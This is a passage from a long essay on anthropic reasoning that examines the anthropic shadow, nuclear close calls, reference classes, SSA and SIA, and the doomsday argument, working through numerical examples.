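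That seems too optimistic, because whether ants belong to the reference class matters for just the kind of question that Shulman and Bostrom ask. Suppose each of the thousand planets has a million ants on either hypothesis, and the question is whether a person evolves there as well. On the robust hypothesis, a person evolves on every planet with probability 0.1 and otherwise on none. On the sensitive hypothesis, a person evolves on exactly a hundred planets. If only people belong to the reference class, the odds are again 10 to 1 in favour of sensitivity. If ants belong to it too, a member picked at random is ten times as likely to be a person when every planet has one as when a hundred do. This cancels the sensitive hypothesis's advantage, so the odds are even.

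Other animals provide evidence that depends less on such choices. We could have existed even if octopuses had never become intelligent, but not if our own ancestors had never evolved large brains. Octopuses, crows and elephants descend from a common ancestor something like a flatworm, and each lineage evolved intelligence separately. Slides by Shulman, which the research institute MIRI published, list possible explanations. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such an ancestor. There may instead be a hard step between the intelligence of a crow or a chimpanzee and ours. Or a lucky accident may have come earlier, if the flatworm-like ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was easy to extend.

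We can't determine from the animals which of these is right, but they rule out some versions of Hard Intelligence, such as one in which flatworms were extremely unlikely to evolve into anything as clever as an octopus. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, if one rejects SIA, the evidence is still compatible with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. But because the evidence rules out many ways that could have been true, they think it should make us somewhat more confident that engineers can build intelligence.

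## Does our survival hide how dangerous the past was?

Once life had begun on Earth, an asteroid or a volcano could still have ended it. Geologists can study only the disasters that life survived, because nobody would be here to study one that had ended it. Some writers argue that this selection effect, called the anthropic shadow, makes the past look safer than it was. If they are right, our survival took more luck than we would infer from the geological record, and the usual estimates of natural dangers are too low.

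Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that vacuum decay is extremely rare. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Observers can only ever find that their own planet has escaped so far. In their view, our survival therefore does not seem to rule out even the possibility that vacuum decay typically sterilises a cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years.

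At that rate, a planet's chance of lasting four billion years would be about 1 in 10<sup>170,000</sup>. In a large enough universe, some planet would last that long anyway, and its inhabitants would wonder about their luck. But this argument replaces the evidence "our planet survived" with "some planet survived", the same swap that produced the 10 to 1 odds in the example of the fumes.

### The supervolcano model

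Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate the supposed bias with a supervolcano. They have in mind an eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, which may have reduced the human population to about a thousand people 74,000 years ago. Suppose that in some period of the past there was a chance P of such an eruption, and that humanity would survive one with probability Q. Given that humanity is still here, the probability that there was an eruption is

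PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

The numerator is the chance that an eruption happens and people survive it. The denominator is the chance that people survive, with or without an eruption. If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, the result is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 1/11. Survivors would therefore find an eruption in their past only one time in eleven, although the true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

The factor grows as eruptions get deadlier, and it has no upper limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They expect the bias to affect any hazard that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, such as asteroid impacts, if we estimate its frequency mainly from traces on Earth. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit a million years ago, nobody would be here to find the crater,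 so they think the absence of such craters does not show that such impacts are very improbable. They worry less about estimates for exploding stars, because astronomers can count those in other galaxies.

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives what survivors should expect to find when the chance of eruption is already known. A geologist knows what is in the rocks and has to estimate the chance of eruption from that.

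### Two effects that cancel

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, extends the model to a long series of generations, with the same chance P of an eruption before each one. Jack, who lives in a late generation, knows Q and counts the eruptions in the geological record. Thomas argues that Jack should conclude P is close to the frequency he observes, just as he would estimate a coin's bias from a long run of tosses.

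He argues that long survival is evidence that P is low, since frequent eruptions would probably have killed everyone by now. But given that life survived, the record is evidence that P is higher than the observed frequency, as the factor of 5.5 suggests. He concludes that these two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to P.

To see the cancellation, suppose eleven periods have passed with one eruption, Q is 1/10, and Jack wants to compare two values of P.

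| | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that life survives all eleven periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 1/11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given that life survives | 0.39 | 0.099 | 1/2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Chance of both | 0.00054 | 0.039 | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

If we take Jack's survival for granted, the record in the second row favours the higher chance. But his survival is also part of his evidence, and it favours the lower chance much more strongly. The final odds of 72 to 1 are the same as he would get if the eruptions were harmless and he had counted one in eleven periods.

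The odds agree because once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, P has no bearing on whether people survived them. They survived one eruption with probability 1/10, whatever the chance of its occurring. The general formula that Ćirković and colleagues give for a series of disasters has the same feature. If N disasters could have happened, each with probability α, and each would be lethal with probability β, then the probability that an observer exists and finds k disasters in the past is

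(number of ways to choose k out of N) × α<sup>k</sup>(1 − α)<sup>N−k</sup> × (1 − β)<sup>k</sup>

Survival affects only the last factor, which does not contain α. With the independent priors they assume for α and β, an observer who knows k will therefore estimate α exactly as if no disaster could have been lethal.

Thomas thinks that Jack can learn from the past even when every eruption is fatal. Jack knows without looking at any rocks that there were no eruptions, so he should conclude that P is close to zero. P is probably somewhat above zero, but the same is true of the chance of heads for a coin that has landed tails a thousand times in a row.

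### A barking dog and a Martian

A defender of the anthropic shadow may object that Jack differs from someone tossing a coin, because Jack would not exist if the tosses had gone the other way. Thomas answers by changing the coin example step by step until it matches Jack's situation.

He begins with Jacob, who tosses a coin many times to find its bias. In the next case, Jacob has a dog that sometimes barks when the coin lands heads, but this time she stays silent. If Jacob has forgotten to count the heads, her silence suggests that there were few of them. If he has counted them, her silence adds nothing to what he knows about the coin, because her chance of staying silent depends only on how many heads there were. In this analogy, heads represents an eruption and a bark represents a fatal one.

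*Against Anthropic Shadow* gives a similar example in which some catastrophes permanently turn a planet's sky from blue to green. People who still have a blue sky will on average find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would produce. But a blue sky is also more likely if catastrophes are rare, so once they have counted the past catastrophes, they can ignore the sky's colour when estimating the rate.

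Next, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives at the same time as Jack but on Mars, where no volcano could threaten her. She studies Earth's history and would have existed even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so none of that history is hidden from her. She finds the same eruptions as Jack and should estimate P from their frequency.

Jack and Jill can tell each other everything they know, including how the volcanoes work, how often they have erupted, and that both of them exist. The only important difference is then that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Given what they share, each must be either Jack or Jill whatever the value of P, and Thomas sees no reason why being Jack should be more likely on one value than another. So if Jill should trust the record, Jack should too. She could have found a fatal eruption and he could not, but that doesn't change the evidence they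 actually have.

This also explains why it is misleading to compare Jack's record with the catch from a net that lets small fish through. Suppose the fisherman knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The large holes are then good evidence that there are no small fish, even though he could not have caught one. To judge what a catch shows about the pond, we also have to consider what we can infer from the net. In Jack's case, the "net" is the existence of his generation, which would be very improbable if fatal eruptions were common.

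*Against Anthropic Shadow* gives a more practical reason not to take survival for granted. In its example, you play Russian roulette with one of two guns, chosen at random. One fires 999 times in a thousand and the other once in a thousand. You pull the trigger and live. If surviving were no evidence of which gun you had, you would be happy to use the other gun for a second round. But a player who plans to switch must face the dangerous gun once, so his chance of surviving both rounds is about one in a thousand, compared with about a half for a player who plans to keep the same gun.

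### Which chances should one trust?

Thomas assumes in his reply that Jacob, knowing who he is, should give heads a credence equal to its known chance. A critic could reject this seemingly obvious premise, since it causes trouble if the toss affects how many people there are.

Suppose a fair coin decides how many people the world contains, ten on heads or a hundred on tails, and Jacob is one of them either way. He temporarily forgets who he is and thinks he could equally well be any of them. If his credence in heads is then 1/2, it must change when he remembers that he is Jacob. He had a one in ten chance of being Jacob on heads and a one in a hundred chance on tails, so the odds become 10 to 1 in favor of heads. To reach even odds after remembering, he would have had to start with a credence in heads of only 1/11. His credence can therefore match the coin's chance either before or after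 he remembers who he is, but not at both times.

Thomas says he should match it afterwards. We know how to reason about coins in ordinary life, whereas nobody is ever completely ignorant of who, where and when they are. Otherwise, every estimate of a chance would depend on speculation about how the result might eventually affect population size. That is a good reason to prefer his premise, although it won't persuade someone who thinks the forgetful Jacob is the right starting point for all reasoning.

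Such a critic would think frequent eruptions more likely, because they cut history short and so leave the world with fewer people. This is the Doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end soon because we would otherwise be surprisingly early members of it. It would affect Jill's estimate as much as Jack's, even though no catastrophe on Earth could have prevented her from existing. So even if the critic is right, the adjustment has nothing to do with catastrophes being impossible to discover.

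A commenter in a forum thread on *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* separates the two effects with an example. The annual risk of an eruption that causes extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10, and you consider the two equally likely. The world will last at most two years, with one inhabitant in each, and you live in the second. Ordinary updating reduces the probability of the higher risk from 1/2 to 5/14, or about 36 per cent. SIA gives the same answer, as does SSA with everyone in the reference class. If the world might last a third year, SSA instead gives about 40 per cent, but only because you might then have found yourself in that third year. In either case, surviving the first year lowers your estimate of the risk.

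Survival would be no evidence about past danger only if you chose a date first and then chose a world from those still inhabited on that date. The commenter doubts that anybody endorses this. *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the shadow can return if there are very many inhabited planets and the reference class contains only observers at the same point in their planet's history as ours. "The same point" is hard to define for aliens. Their planet might have formed as long ago as ours but acquired life much later, or they might have developed language much sooner. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* concludes that SSA and SIA both reject the shadow, even if there is only one world.

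### How much the long record can tell us

If survival is good evidence, the simplest way to estimate natural dangers is to see how long we have lasted. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) do this in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a constant one-in-14,000 chance of ending the species each year, it would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. At one in 87,000, its chance would have been about one in ten. They conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000.

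They worried that selection might distort even this estimate. A species may need a long time to develop before any of its members can study fossils, so those who do will always find that their species has survived for a long time. To correct for this, they took it as given that humans became observers at some point, and asked what further evidence the length of our survival provides. If it takes exactly 200,000 years to produce an observer and we have only just reached that point, the length of our survival provides no further evidence, because any species with observers must have survived that long.

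Thomas objects that this discards most of the evidence. A species is much more likely to last until it produces observers if its extinction risk is low, so the fact that humans became observers is itself evidence of a low risk. The full evidence is that humans survived 200,000 years and became observers within that time. Its probability is the probability of surviving that long, multiplied by the probability that survivors become observers by then. The second factor does not depend on the extinction rate, so the estimate is the same as one that ignores selection effects. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already concluded that survivorship bias was unlikely to affect their limits, so Thomas's correction changes their method more than their result.

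He similarly corrects the method Tegmark and Bostrom used to try to get around the shadow. They noted that other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes, and we could have survived to see it if they had. Vacuum decay is harder to rule out, because it would reach us as soon as we could see it, so they considered when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough for a planet to form late and still produce observers, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which they consider late. From this they calculated, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average time before decay strikes a given place is at least 2.5 billion years.

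The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that this argument works only for catastrophes that could happen before the planet existed, which rules out asteroid impacts. If planets face a constant risk only after they form, early and late ones have the same chance of surviving long enough to produce observers, so the Earth's formation date cannot be used to estimate the risk. The objection does not apply to vacuum decay, because it would destroy the region in which a planet might later have formed. Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent in the longer version of their paper and base the limit on vacuum decay.

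Thomas thinks Tegmark and Bostrom did not need to set our survival aside. We know that this part of the universe has gone 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay. Taken at face value, that gives a limit of about 4.5 billion years at the same level of confidence, which is more reassuring than their figure.

None of this proves that we weren't lucky. Sometimes we have other reasons to expect a danger. For example, we can extrapolate from the number of small asteroid impacts to the number of large ones. If the extrapolation predicts one lethal impact over some period, the chance of having none is about 37 per cent, so the absence of lethal craters is little reason to doubt it. If it predicts ten, the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000, and the extrapolation is probably wrong. Commenters on *Anthropically Blind* debate such cases, and one is suspicious of any theory in which disasters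 stop just short of the size that would kill us, because it seems to require "anthropic angels" that protect us. The suspicion is reasonable if the theory involves a sudden drop in frequency at that size, but large impacts can also be rare because frequency falls smoothly with size.

For natural dangers, then, the anthropic shadow is no reason to think our past was more finely balanced than it looks. The long record suggests that lethal events were rare, and if so, we needed little luck to survive. Most planets may still be much more dangerous than ours, but our own prospects depend on the danger on this one.

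### What nuclear close calls can show

The record for nuclear weapons is much shorter, and Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude them from their limit. The anthropic shadow also hides less of this record, because it hides only wars that would have killed everyone. Survivors would have recorded a war that killed half of humanity, so the lack of any such record is ordinary evidence that no such war happened.

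Even without any bias, our survival doesn't tell us much about the past risk of nuclear war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, 77 years ago. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year ever since, the chance of avoiding a nuclear war would be about 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would be 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent, 93 per cent. Our record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent, but it favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only 2 to 1.

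Close calls give us more evidence. They include the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, as well as accidents with nuclear weapons. In January 1961, an American bomber crashed in North Carolina with two hydrogen bombs on board. A single switch kept one from exploding, and the other's arm/safe switch was found in the "arm" position. In September 1980, a tool dropped in a missile silo in Arkansas led to an explosion that threw a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships trapped the Soviet submarine B-59, and by one account Vasili Arkhipov was the only officer who opposed firing its nuclear torpedo. In January 1995, a scientific rocket launched from Norway looked enough like a missile that the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had to decide whether to retaliate.

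It is tempting to treat the length of such a list as a measure of the danger. But each close call that ends well is also evidence that close calls tend to end well. Suppose each year brings a serious incident with some unknown probability, and each incident leads to war with another, and that we start with no idea of either, giving every value from 0 to 1 equal weight. After 77 years with incidents in k of them and no war, the expected annual risk of war is

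(k + 1) ÷ (79 × (k + 2))

With no incidents, the estimated chance of war is about 0.6 per cent. With ten peaceful incidents, it is about 1.2 per cent, and further peaceful incidents cannot raise it above 1.3 per cent. Ten incidents make another seem more likely, but because all ten ended peacefully, they also lower the expected chance that an incident leads to war to one in twelve.

We can learn much more from the details of the incidents than from their number. If one switch out of four prevented an explosion, engineers can test switches of that type to find out how often they fail. The engineers will survive the test whether or not a switch fails, so no selection effect can distort the result. If the switches fail often, we were lucky that there was no explosion in North Carolina, but if they almost never fail, that outcome was nearly certain.

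Close calls can also be direct evidence of a high-sensitivity world, without any anthropic reasoning, because they identify the small thing that would have had to be different. But it is easy to overstate what depended on it. An incident can be extremely sensitive to a single switch even if humanity's survival does not depend on that switch at all. If Stanislav Petrov had reported the false alarm in 1983 as a real attack, his superiors might still have recognised the mistake, and an accidental explosion in Arkansas might have killed a great many people without starting a war.

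Commenters on *Anthropically Blind* discuss whether a string of convenient accidents at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might be a sign of selection. Suppose a collider would destroy the world if anyone ran it, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down first. All the survivors would then remember a breakdown. But the chance that the machine breaks down and people are alive to notice is one in a thousand whether the collider is deadly or harmless. The breakdown is therefore no evidence that the machine was dangerous. One commenter likewise denies that such accidents are evidence for the anthropic shadow.

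### Do lucky escapes point to destroyed worlds?

The nuclear fine-tuning argument, from an essay on an online forum, treats the close calls like the life-friendly constants of physics. The essay gives each of four incidents a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the chance of surviving all four is 1 in 16. Adding other dangers raises the estimated chance of a global nuclear catastrophe before 2020 to 95 per cent. Surviving by luck seems less strange if there are many worlds, because some of them were bound to be lucky. On this view, we live in one of the lucky worlds, and most of the others have had a nuclear catastrophe.

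Treating each incident as a coin toss is an assumption, and humanity's survival is evidence against it. Suppose we had thought two hypotheses equally likely, one in which each incident had a 50 per cent chance of causing a war and one in which each had a 5 per cent chance. Humanity would survive all four incidents with probability 0.06 under the first and 0.81 under the second, so its survival favours the lower figure by 13 to 1.

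Even if we knew that the risks were that high, other worlds would not explain our escape. They would not have improved this world's chances, so inferring them from its survival is the inverse gambler's fallacy again. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) partly defends such inferences in the case of life. It argues that selection explains why nobody observes a lifeless world but not why there is a world with life, so that question remains open. But it concedes that the argument depends on rejecting the view that we should take life's existence as given. Nuclear history also offers an ordinary explanation that cosmology may lack, namely that the weapons and the people in charge of them were safer than they seemed.

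Someone might believe in many worlds for other reasons, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, but a 50 per cent risk would still not mean that half of those worlds were destroyed. The figure may only reflect our ignorance of Arkhipov's character, and he might have refused to fire in nearly every branch that split off that week.

The anthropic shadow is still a popular idea. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) applied it to world politics, and a commenter compared this to believing that God has given our souls a psychic power that protects civilisation from extinction. The comparison is fair if someone expects selection to keep us safe in future, because selection has no effect on missiles. But the nuclear fine-tuning argument claims the opposite, that we are in more danger than our history suggests.

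It supports that claim by counting people. A world after a nuclear catastrophe is assumed to have only 5 per cent of the usual population, so a person picked at random in the 2020s would probably come from a world that had escaped. Suppose there are 100 worlds, each with 100 people unless war strikes. If war strikes 95 of them, those worlds have five people each, or 475 in total, while the other five worlds have 500. Just over half of all people would then find no catastrophe in their past, even though 95 per cent of the worlds had one.

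The argument's own numbers do not support its conclusion that our peaceful record is no evidence about the risk. If war strikes five of the hundred worlds, 99.7 per cent of people alive in the 2020s find a peaceful past, compared with 51 per cent if it strikes 95. A peaceful past therefore still favours the safer hypothesis by about 2 to 1. Counting worlds instead of people, the odds would be 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. The difference comes entirely from counting only people alive in the 2020s, which leaves out nearly everyone the war killed.

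## Who counts as an observer, and how does that change the answer?

The nuclear fine-tuning argument reached its conclusion by counting only people alive in the 2020s as observers. The choice of whom to count, called the reference class, can make strong evidence worthless. The comments on *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a forum post about the anthropic shadow, give a simple example.

Suppose a hundred planets each go through a cold war. If the risk of nuclear extinction is high, exactly one planet survives, and if it is low, 90 do. You start out thinking the two are equally likely. A billion people live on each planet before its war, and another billion live on each surviving planet afterwards. You learn that you live after your planet's war, but you don't know what happened on the others. Under either hypothesis some planets survive and others don't, so you are asking how much luck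 your planet needed, not whether the world is robust or sensitive to fine details.

If your reference class contains only people who live after a war, everyone in it is in your situation whichever hypothesis is true, so the probability of high risk stays at 50 per cent. If the class contains everyone, those who live after a war make up 1 unit in 101 under high risk and 90 in 190 under low risk. The second share is about 48 times the first, so the probability of high risk falls to about 2 per cent. Under SIA, you compare the numbers of people in your situation rather than their shares. There are 90 units under low risk and 1 under high risk, so the probability of high risk is about 1.1 per cent.

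The arithmetic is easy to get wrong. One commenter first gave the low-risk share as 10 in 110 because they confused the ten planets that die with the 90 that live. This mistake would have put high risk at about 10 per cent.

### One planet and two

The post describes a universe with only one inhabited planet, where a cold war happens with probability 0.5. The planet's "latent" risk is equally likely to be high or low. A cold war would cause extinction with probability 0.99 if the risk is high and 0.1 if it is low. A billion people live before the time of the war, and another billion live after it unless everyone has died.

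Suppose someone learns that he lives after a cold war. His planet survived, and it was either high-risk, with a 1 per cent chance of survival, or low-risk, with a 90 per cent chance. Half of all people live after the war in either case, so under SSA the shares cancel and the odds are 90 to 1 in favour of low risk. Under SIA, the probability of high risk is already only 43.6 per cent before he learns the date, because extinction makes the population smaller. Once he learns that he lives after the war, the odds under SIA are also 90 to 1.

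According to the post, SSA and SIA disagree only when the universes that remain possible have different populations. This can happen with just two planets that each survive a war independently, with probability 0.01 if the risk is high and 0.9 if it is low. If you live after the war, either your planet alone survived and the universe has three units of people, or both planets survived and it has four. A second survivor doubles the number of people in your situation, which matters under SIA, but raises their share of the population, which matters under SSA, only from a third to a half. Because a second survivor is much more likely if the risk is low, SIA favours low risk more strongly, by 90 to 1 compared with 70 to 1 under SSA.

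| Probability of high risk | SSA, only people after a war | SSA, everyone | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planet | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Two planets | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| A hundred planets, of which 1 or 90 survive | 50% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

With one planet, even the narrow class gives the same answer as the others, because a universe without survivors has nobody in the class and is excluded. As the number of planets grows, it becomes certain on both hypotheses that somebody survives, so survival provides less and less evidence about which is true. This explains the earlier finding that the anthropic shadow returns only with many planets and a reference class of people at the same stage of history as oneself.

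One commenter's proposal might justify choosing that class. It counts only people who think about anthropic reasoning, most of whom took it up after the Cold War had ended. There is some basis for this limit, since nobody else asks the question. But the physicist Ken Olum, in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, gives a good reason not to leave people out because they don't ask. His example is the Higgs boson, which nobody had detected when he wrote. Physicists inferred that it must be heavier than a certain mass, since their experiments would probably have detected a lighter one. Civilisations that have found the particle no longer wonder what it weighs. If we count only those who still wonder, everyone in the class has failed to find it, whatever its mass, so the failure is no evidence about the mass.

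Another oddity, according to the post, is that people who use a reference class that begins after the Cold War learn nothing from having survived it, but would treat surviving a second cold war as evidence in the ordinary way.

### The price of a wide class

Widening the class causes its own problem if the survivors have a long future. If each survivor in the hundred-planet example has 100 units of people after its war, the first of those units makes up 1 in 200 of all the people under high risk, and the 90 such units under low risk make up 90 in 9,100. If you know you are in one of these first units, the odds in favour of low risk are about 2 to 1, down from 48 to 1, and high risk has a probability of 34 per cent. If each survivor has 10,000 units to come, that probability is almost 50 per cent again. Under SIA, it is 1.1 per cent in every case.

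This rise comes from learning that you are not one of the many later people, rather than from the hidden catastrophes. John Leslie, who credited Carter with the idea, applied the same reasoning to humanity as a whole and arrived at the doomsday argument.

Suppose that humanity will number either 200 billion people in all or, if it spreads through the galaxy, 200 trillion. *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki, 2021) cites an estimate that about 109 billion people have lived so far. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, your chance of having your particular place in the birth order is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. The odds therefore shift by 1,000 to 1 towards the smaller population, and someone who thought an early end had a 1 per cent probability should now raise that to 91 per cent. Under SIA, the larger population is also favoured by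 1,000 to 1 because it contains more people, so the two shifts cancel and the probability of an early end stays at 1 per cent.

The doomsday argument gets its strength only from the size of the population, because the more people there are, the smaller the chance of being any given one of them. People often explain it instead by saying that it would be strange to live so near the beginning of history. Lacki parodies this explanation with a parable in which a teacher declares that it would be strange to live at the exact centre of history. The teacher concludes with 95 per cent confidence that the number of people still to come is not between about 100 and 120 billion, which still allows an endless future. One can rule out any range of futures in this way by choosing which place in history to call special.

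The order of birth doesn't matter either. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal describes a Himalayan village of a hundred people who know that nobody lives higher up, but not whether the world contains a few million people or a few billion. Living in the highest village is no guide to how many people live below, since every world has a highest village. Yet doomsday reasoning implies that the villagers should favour a few million by a thousand to one, because in a larger world they would be less likely to be among the highest hundred.

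The doomsday argument also depends on the reference class. If the class includes other intelligent species and you know how their lifespans vary, then under SSA you should expect to belong to one of the populous, long-lived species. Neal shows that this exactly cancels the pessimism you get from being early in your own species' history. If you don't know how long species typically last, being early is a reason for pessimism about all species.

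Olum finds that SSA conflicts with what we observe even if we count only the people who exist now. He assumes that a civilisation that has settled its galaxy has a billion times as many members as ours, and that one in ten civilisations in a very large universe has done so. All but one person in a hundred million would then belong to a large civilisation, yet we do not. Our position is unsurprising if we sample civilisations instead of people, since nine in ten are small. Olum objects that if you joined an experiment with equal numbers of groups of 10 and groups of 1,000, you should certainly expect to be in a group of 1,000. He concludes that either almost no civilisation spreads or something is wrong with the reasoning. SIA avoids the conflict. His universe contains nine tenths as many people in our position as it would if no civilisation had spread, so under SIA our position is hardly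 any evidence against his scenario.

Bostrom proposes that we trust an anthropic conclusion only if it holds for a wide range of reference classes. The doomsday argument fails this test, and so does the 50 per cent figure for the hundred cold wars, which no longer follows once the class includes people who lived before the wars.

Lacki found that Bostrom's test is passed even by an argument for solipsism, the idea that you are the only conscious being and everyone else is an illusion, which nobody should accept. If its prior probability is one in a billion, and your chance of being you was about 1 in 100 billion if other people are real and 1 if they are not, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of solipsism. A class of all vertebrates would raise those odds, and even a class of people alive today gives about 8 to 1. The conclusion goes away only if the class shrinks to you at this moment,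 or to something nearly as small, and then hardly any anthropic argument works. Passing Bostrom's test is therefore weak support for an argument, though failing it is a fair reason to reject one.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA avoids all this because its results don't depend on the choice of reference class, as long as the class includes everyone who shares your evidence. Neal treats SIA as a correction that multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the size of the class. This cancels SSA's division by that size, so each hypothesis is weighted by the number of people who would share your evidence if it were true.

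Bostrom's main objection to SIA is the case of the Presumptuous Philosopher, in which two cosmological theories fit the data equally well. One implies that the universe contains about ten trillion intelligent species, and the other that it contains about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first is a trillion times more likely. Hardly any experiment could change his mind, because the chance that the experimenters blundered or cheated is much greater than one in a trillion. Lacki remarks that the doomsday argument leads to equally presumptuous conclusions in favor of theories with fewer observers.

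Neal defends the philosopher in one type of case, using a theory from 1983 that planets like Earth form only in a certain ring of the galaxy. Suppose the ring contains a tenth of the stars, and a rival theory says such planets form everywhere. SIA favours the rival by 10 to 1, since it implies ten times as many people. Now imagine that creatures made of plasma live in every star, in equal numbers on either theory, and that those in our Sun talk to us. They learn that people live on one of their star's planets. This was ten times as likely if such planets form everywhere, so by ordinary reasoning the creatures also favour the rival by 10 to 1. Then measurements show that the Sun lies in the ring. Life on Earth is now equally likely on both theories, so the creatures return to even odds, and so do humans who accept SIA.

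A human who uses SSA with a reference class of only planet-dwellers starts at even odds and ends up favouring the ring by 10 to 1. He disagrees with the creatures in the Sun, although they have the same information. He could remove the disagreement by including them in his reference class, but his opinion about planets would then depend on how many creatures live in stars.

The defence works for theories that differ on how densely life occurs, but not for theories that differ on the size of the universe, because the creatures in the Sun would also favour the larger universe. Neal concedes that his own method favours a universe of 10<sup>24</sup> galaxies over one of 10<sup>12</sup> by a trillion to one, and that this seems unreasonable to most people. He answers that nobody has a sound basis for assigning prior probabilities to sizes of universe. That may be so, but it doesn't show that those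 odds are right. The problem is less serious for an estimate of nuclear risk, since the hypotheses we compare there don't usually differ on how large the universe is.

### Memories instead of samples

Neal prefers to avoid both SSA and SIA. His method calculates how probable it is, under each hypothesis, that someone exists with exactly your memories. He calls this full non-indexical conditioning because it leaves out the "indexical" fact that you are that person. Brewer and colleagues keep that fact, which is why Neal's method favors hypotheses with large populations and theirs does not.

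This avoids the mistake of updating on "somebody survived" because it uses much more detailed evidence. Neal illustrates the difference with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, each number being equally likely. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If your evidence were only that some subject got this sequence, you would come to think 20 subjects about seven times as likely as one, and any other sequence would have led you to the same conclusion. But your evidence also includes your age, your hair colour, your opinion of rice pudding and the rest of your memories. Each subject has some tiny probability ε of matching all of this, so the probability that at least one of n subjects matches is almost exactly nε. Twenty subjects are therefore 20 times as likely as one, whatever the coin tosses were. This is the right result, because a larger experiment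 was more likely to recruit you.

In the hundred-planet example, a person with your memories, including memories of a past cold war, is 90 times as likely to exist if 90 planets survive as if only one does. Neal's method therefore gives high risk a probability of 1.1 per cent, as SIA does. The method also implies that ants don't matter to the question of how easily people evolve, because no ant has your memories.

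The formula nε holds only while it is much smaller than 1. If the universe is so large that the probability of somebody having your memories is close to 1 on every hypothesis, your memories are not evidence for one hypothesis over another. Neal calculates that a brain of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons storing one bit each could hold about 10 to the power of 30 billion different sets of memories, whereas he estimates that the part of the universe we can see contains at most about 10<sup>42</sup> observers. Duplicates therefore require a vastly larger universe, and for most of his paper he assumes that we don't live in one. But Olum points out that inflation, the leading theory of the very early universe, generally implies that space is infinite. In an infinite universe, Neal's method would return the probability in the cold wars example to 50 per cent.

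The method also leads to overconfident conclusions. Suppose you calculate from Newton's theory of gravity that the galaxy has a thousand planets like Earth, then use Einstein's theory and get a billion. Because you may have made a mistake, you consider the two figures equally likely. Neal admits that his method would then favour the billion by a million to one, before you had checked your calculations.

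He has a partial answer, which is that other civilisations could have prevented us from existing, for instance by settling the Earth first. Let p measure how easily civilisations arise, and let cp be the number of them that we should expect to have interfered with us. The probability that someone with your memories exists is then proportional to

p × exp(−cp)

This is greatest when cp is 1. The method therefore favours a moderate density of civilisations over a crowded galaxy, which removes much of the presumption. But this answer does not apply to civilisations too far away to reach us, so the method still favours larger universes.

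Lacki's approach, which he calls fine-graining, separates beliefs about what the world is like from beliefs about where in the world one is. He splits each theory into detailed versions that specify which individual observes what. Suppose an urn contains either one ball or ten, and each of a hundred people at a conference draws a ball and puts it back. You draw number 1. Somebody was nearly certain to draw it either way, but if there are ten balls, you draw it in only a tenth of the detailed versions. You should therefore favour the single ball by 10 to 1, without having to assume that you are typical.

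The same reasoning applies to the planets. If one planet in a hundred survives, the Earth survives in one version out of 100, and if 90 survive, it survives in 90 versions out of 100, so the odds are again 90 to 1. This reasoning doesn't support the doomsday argument, because a humanity of 200 billion and a humanity of 200 trillion both contain a 109-billionth person. Learning that you are that person changes only your belief about where you are.

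When people cannot tell which of several observers they are, Lacki gives each possible location a weight, and he has to decide which hypotheses should share a set of weights. He admits that his rule for this has no clear justification except that it gives the answers he considers right, and it also gives some he considers wrong. For example, suppose an experiment wakes you on Monday only, on Tuesday only, or on both days, and you never remember an earlier waking. By Lacki's rules, whether you learn that today is Monday or Tuesday, you should lean towards thinking that the experiment wakes you on both days. You could have drawn that conclusion without asking what day it was, which is the same problem as with the coloured lamps.

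SIA, Neal's method and Lacki's give about the same answer for a past danger, and SSA comes close unless the reference class is very narrow or the future very long. The four methods disagree much more about things nobody has seen, such as the size of the universe and the number of people still to come.

### Counting observations and counting minds

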